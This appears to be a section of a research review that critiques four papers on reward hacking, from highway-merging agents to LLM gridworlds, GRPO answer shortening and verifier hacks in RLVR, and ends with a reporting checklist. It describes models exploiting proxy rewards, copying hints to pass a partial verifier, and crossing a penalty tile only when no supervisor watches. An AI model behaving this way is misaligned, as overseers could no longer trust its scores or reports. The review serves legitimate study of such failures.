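### Sudden shifts in larger networks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and judged them by a separate true reward. The largest networks had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. For four of those five, the drop was sudden and came with a change in behaviour.

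In one highway task, the designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. The agent drives a car that must merge from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while large ones stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp, but commutes got longer because the stopped car's passengers were stuck.

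Pan and colleagues came close to scoring an intended policy under the proxy, though that was not their aim. They plotted both rewards for every network size, and the small networks that merged earned less proxy reward than the large ones that stopped. A better driver might still earn more by merging than by stopping. Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 20 metres per second while the ramp car stands still, for an average of 400/21, or about 19.0. Merging scores lower than stopping if it slows all 21 cars to 18, but a skilled merge that slows them only to 19.5 scores higher, and the proxy then ranks the intended behaviour first.

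They also used only one algorithm per task: PPO for the highway and the epidemic, SAC for insulin and IMPALA for Riverraid. All four sudden shifts occurred in the tasks trained with PPO, so the suddenness could come from the rewards, the tasks or PPO. The critic also grew with the policy, so larger networks may have had better advantage estimates.

Broken training is unlikely to explain the highway result, because it would normally lower the proxy reward, which rose. The result fits the any-optimiser claim, which predicts a failure that grows with the return, but one algorithm per task is too few to establish that claim.

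Two of the other experiments look more like ties. When Pan and colleagues gave the cars finer control of their acceleration, or gave the epidemic agent more accurate infection data, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same. The proxy therefore gave the agent little reason to choose the worse behaviour.

The insulin task raises the different problem of whose intentions count. The proxy measured medical risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave more insulin and raised the total cost of treatment. Many doctors would probably prefer that treatment.

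### Three different failures in gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds for language models that read the grid as text. It trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on four environments with GRPO. The models trained on an observed reward, while a hidden reward measured what the designers wanted. Before training, all four models scored near the floor on both rewards, so the gaps described below arose during training.

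The models did well in one environment, Distributional Shift. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures in the other three to poor exploration, with the models settling on the first rewarding strategy they find. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural consequence of optimising proxy rewards with capable models, but their figures suggest a different diagnosis for each environment.

In Boat Race, an agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction around a circuit. The trained models instead stepped on and off a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 22 and the hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao also tested the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking without training it on the task. It completed laps and averaged 48.42 in hidden reward and 24.07 in observed reward, which suggests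 that the observed reward does not favour the exploit, even though the trained models' results alone make it look that way.

The intended behaviour therefore seems to earn at least as much observed reward as the exploit. The comparison is rough, because the larger model saw four past steps instead of two and the figure of 22 is approximate. But if the two behaviours earn nearly the same reward, better exploration might not be enough, since the reward would do little to favour the laps even after a model discovered them.

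In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty. The hidden reward always includes the penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached about 25 in observed reward and 10 in hidden reward. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 in observed reward and 25 in hidden reward, although its training stopped before it converged.

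Çağatan and Zhao write that the larger model also settled on the exploit before finding a safer policy. But they estimate the highest possible observed reward at about 40, so this model can hardly have incurred many penalties. It probably avoided the tile when the supervisor was present and crossed it otherwise. That is close to the best behaviour under the observed reward, so the reward explains the result better than poor exploration does.

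In Island Navigation, the two rewards are identical, so a gap between them cannot explain the failure. The smaller models walked into the water, which ends the episode just as reaching the goal does. Drowning early incurs fewer of the −1 per-step penalties than wandering for a long time, so GRPO reinforced it. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal and earned about 45, far more than the models that drowned, so the written reward favours the goal. This makes the failure an algorithmic artifact, much like the one in Jueng's gridworld with the pit at +5.

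#### What the attempted fixes exclude

GRPO gives every step of an episode the same credit. Çağatan and Zhao tested whether this caused the failures they saw by trying GiGPO, which also compares different actions taken from the same state. The failures in Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation persisted, so coarse credit is unlikely to be their only cause. Çağatan and Zhao show no GiGPO results for Boat Race, where they suggest that coarse credit made the problem worse.

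They also tried to increase exploration. A prompt that encouraged the model to visit new areas delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help either. A small bonus for varied outputs did not fix the failures, and a bonus ten times as large made the outputs incoherent.

These results rule out some simple remedies, but poor exploration could still be a cause. GRPO compared only four attempts at a time, and if none of them takes the safe path, neither algorithm has anything better to reinforce. The ablations also left the group size, the KL penalty and the clipping unchanged, so any of these could have contributed.

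The larger models were never trained on the reward, so their failures are not evidence against it. Their prompts included the grid and the available actions but not the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so its original score was low partly because the prompt omitted the goal.

### Short answers under a small KL penalty

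In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the number puzzle Countdown. As the KL coefficient in GRPO got smaller, the model's answers got shorter, and some contained no reasoning. Lian calls this reward hacking but traces it to the way GRPO averages the loss over each answer's tokens.

These are two different diagnoses. The reward, as Lian describes it, covers correctness and format but not brevity, so a short correct answer in the right format earns no more than a long one. If the averaging made the answers shorter, the behaviour is an algorithmic artifact.

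The evidence that the averaging causes the shortening is mixed. The averaging favours short right answers and long wrong ones, so its overall effect depends on how often the model succeeds. All the GRPO runs at different KL coefficients used the same averaging, so comparing them can show that the KL penalty limits the shortening, but not what causes it.

DAPO, which averages over all the tokens in a group, produced longer answers than GRPO. This fits Lian's explanation, but DAPO also has different clipping limits. With two answers per group and no KL penalty, DAPO's answers also became noticeably shorter, so answers can shrink without GRPO's averaging.

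Lian also suggests that DAPO's loss encourages a model to write more to accumulate rewards along the way. But DAPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, based on the reward for the whole answer, so a model does not collect more reward by writing more.

Short answers may have been good enough for Countdown. Lian found that longer answers were not always more accurate. Accuracy was highest at KL coefficients of 0.0075 and 0.01 and clearly lower at 0.04, the strongest penalty. If short answers are right more often, the model could learn to answer briefly from the correctness reward alone, without exploiting anything.

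Lian reports that a larger format reward counteracts the shortening, but gives no figures. Even if this works, it would not settle the ranking claim. The evidence supports a narrower diagnosis, that the answers became shorter under a weak KL penalty and nothing in the reward discouraged it.

Repeating GRPO at the smallest KL coefficient, but dividing each answer's loss by a constant as Dr. GRPO does, could show whether the averaging shortens the answers. If the answers stay long, the averaging was the cause. If they still shrink, the next step is to compare the accuracy of short and long answers. Both versions would need several seeds, because Lian does not say how many each result used.

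### A measured gap between acceptance and correctness

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training with a *verifier*, a program that accepts or rejects answers. The language model has to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. An answer is correct only if every replacement is right, but the verifier checks just the last two digits. Each prompt also contains a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so the model can pass by copying it.

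They first fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks that the verifier accepts, and 40% answers it rejects. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. On average over five seeds, acceptance rose during training while correctness fell.

This is stronger evidence than odd-looking behaviour or short answers, because Moya and colleagues could check every answer against the full rules. The model was earning almost the maximum reward, so it had not failed to find rewarding answers. The verifier also accepts every correct answer, so training did not penalize correct answers. The models before and after training are a pair of policies that makes the reward hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

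Moya and colleagues prove that the training record is the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, because correctness never affects the verifier's feedback. Better logging therefore would not have revealed the problem. A paper that fully answers the form's questions about settings still needs an independent measure of correctness.

#### Why the starting model matters

The ranking claim still fails, because correct answers and hacks both earn 1. A model that answered every prompt correctly would have an acceptance rate of 100%, slightly above the trained model's 99.4%. As in any tie, the algorithm and the starting model determine the outcome.

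Moya and colleagues work out how this happens when training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. It grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the gradients of the log-probabilities of giving a correct answer, a hack and a rejected answer. The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q if the gradients are fixed.

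Suppose a model chooses among three answers, one of each kind, and a separate parameter controls each answer's score. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so hacks gain share only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers. In a neural network, the answers share parameters, and hacks can gain share even when they make up less than half.

Simulations with a simple policy and exact gradients confirmed that the initial share of hacks among accepted answers matters. When it was 10%, correctness rose throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. These simulations had no sampling noise, clipping or group normalisation, so hacking does not require GRPO's particular features. GRPO may still have made hacking faster or more severe in the language model.

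It is also unclear whether a model would find such a hack unaided, because the examples taught the hack and every prompt contained the hint. Real verifiers sometimes reject correct answers too, and Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover this case.

They also tested a correction that reveals whether some accepted answers are right and makes the known hacks less likely. When every accepted answer was checked, 97.2% of test answers were correct, and when a quarter were checked, 95.2% were, so the model could learn the task. But the correction changes the update rule as well as the feedback, so these results don't isolate the effect of repairing the reward.

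### The four forms

In the table, "code" and "appendix" mean that the main text refers readers there for that kind of detail. "Not found" covers only the text and appendices, so the code may still contain the answer.

| Item | Pan and colleagues | Çağatan and Zhao | Lian | Moya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written reward | Partly | Partly | Partly | Reported |
| 2. Discounting | Code | Not found | Not found | Appendix |
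| 3. Episode ends | Partly | Partly | Partly | Appendix |
| 4. Transformations | Code | Partly | Reported | Appendix |
| 5. Policy update | Code | Partly | Partly | Appendix |
| 6. Penalties | Code | Reported | Reported | Appendix |
| 7. Runs | Not found | Partly | Not found | Partly |
| 8. Intended behaviour | Partly | Partly | Not found | Reported |
| 9. Training objective | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly |
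| 10. Advantage error | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly |
| 11. Exploration | Not found | Partly | Not found | Partly |
| 12. Estimator ablation | Not found | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 13. Planted loophole | Partly | Not found | Not found | Partly |
| 14. Repaired reward | Not found | Not found | Partly | Partly |
| 15. Other optimisers | Not found | Not found | Partly | Partly |

Some of the partial marks are generous. Pan et al. and Moya et al. planted the flaws they studied but did not use them to compare estimators. Moya et al. get partial marks for items 9 and 10 because a correct answer and a hack in the same group earn the same reward and therefore the same advantage.

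Two of the four most useful additions need no training. The other two need a few runs of small models.

| Paper | Cheapest useful addition | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Let the simulator's existing model of a human driver control the merging car, and measure the average speed | If stopping still scores higher, the reward ranks the failure above a competent merge. If merging scores higher, the large networks had missed a better behaviour |
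| Çağatan and Zhao | Script a boat that completes laps, and compute its observed reward under the training settings | If the exploit earns more, the reward is misspecified. If the two tie, the reward leaves the choice open. If the laps earn clearly more, poor exploration is the likelier cause |
| Lian | Repeat GRPO at the smallest KL coefficient with a constant divisor in the loss | If answers stay long, the averaging shortened them. If they shrink, it was not necessary |
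| Moya and colleagues | Run GRPO from the same starting models with a verifier that checks every digit | If correctness rises, the incomplete check was necessary for the failure. If it still falls, something else in the training is at fault |
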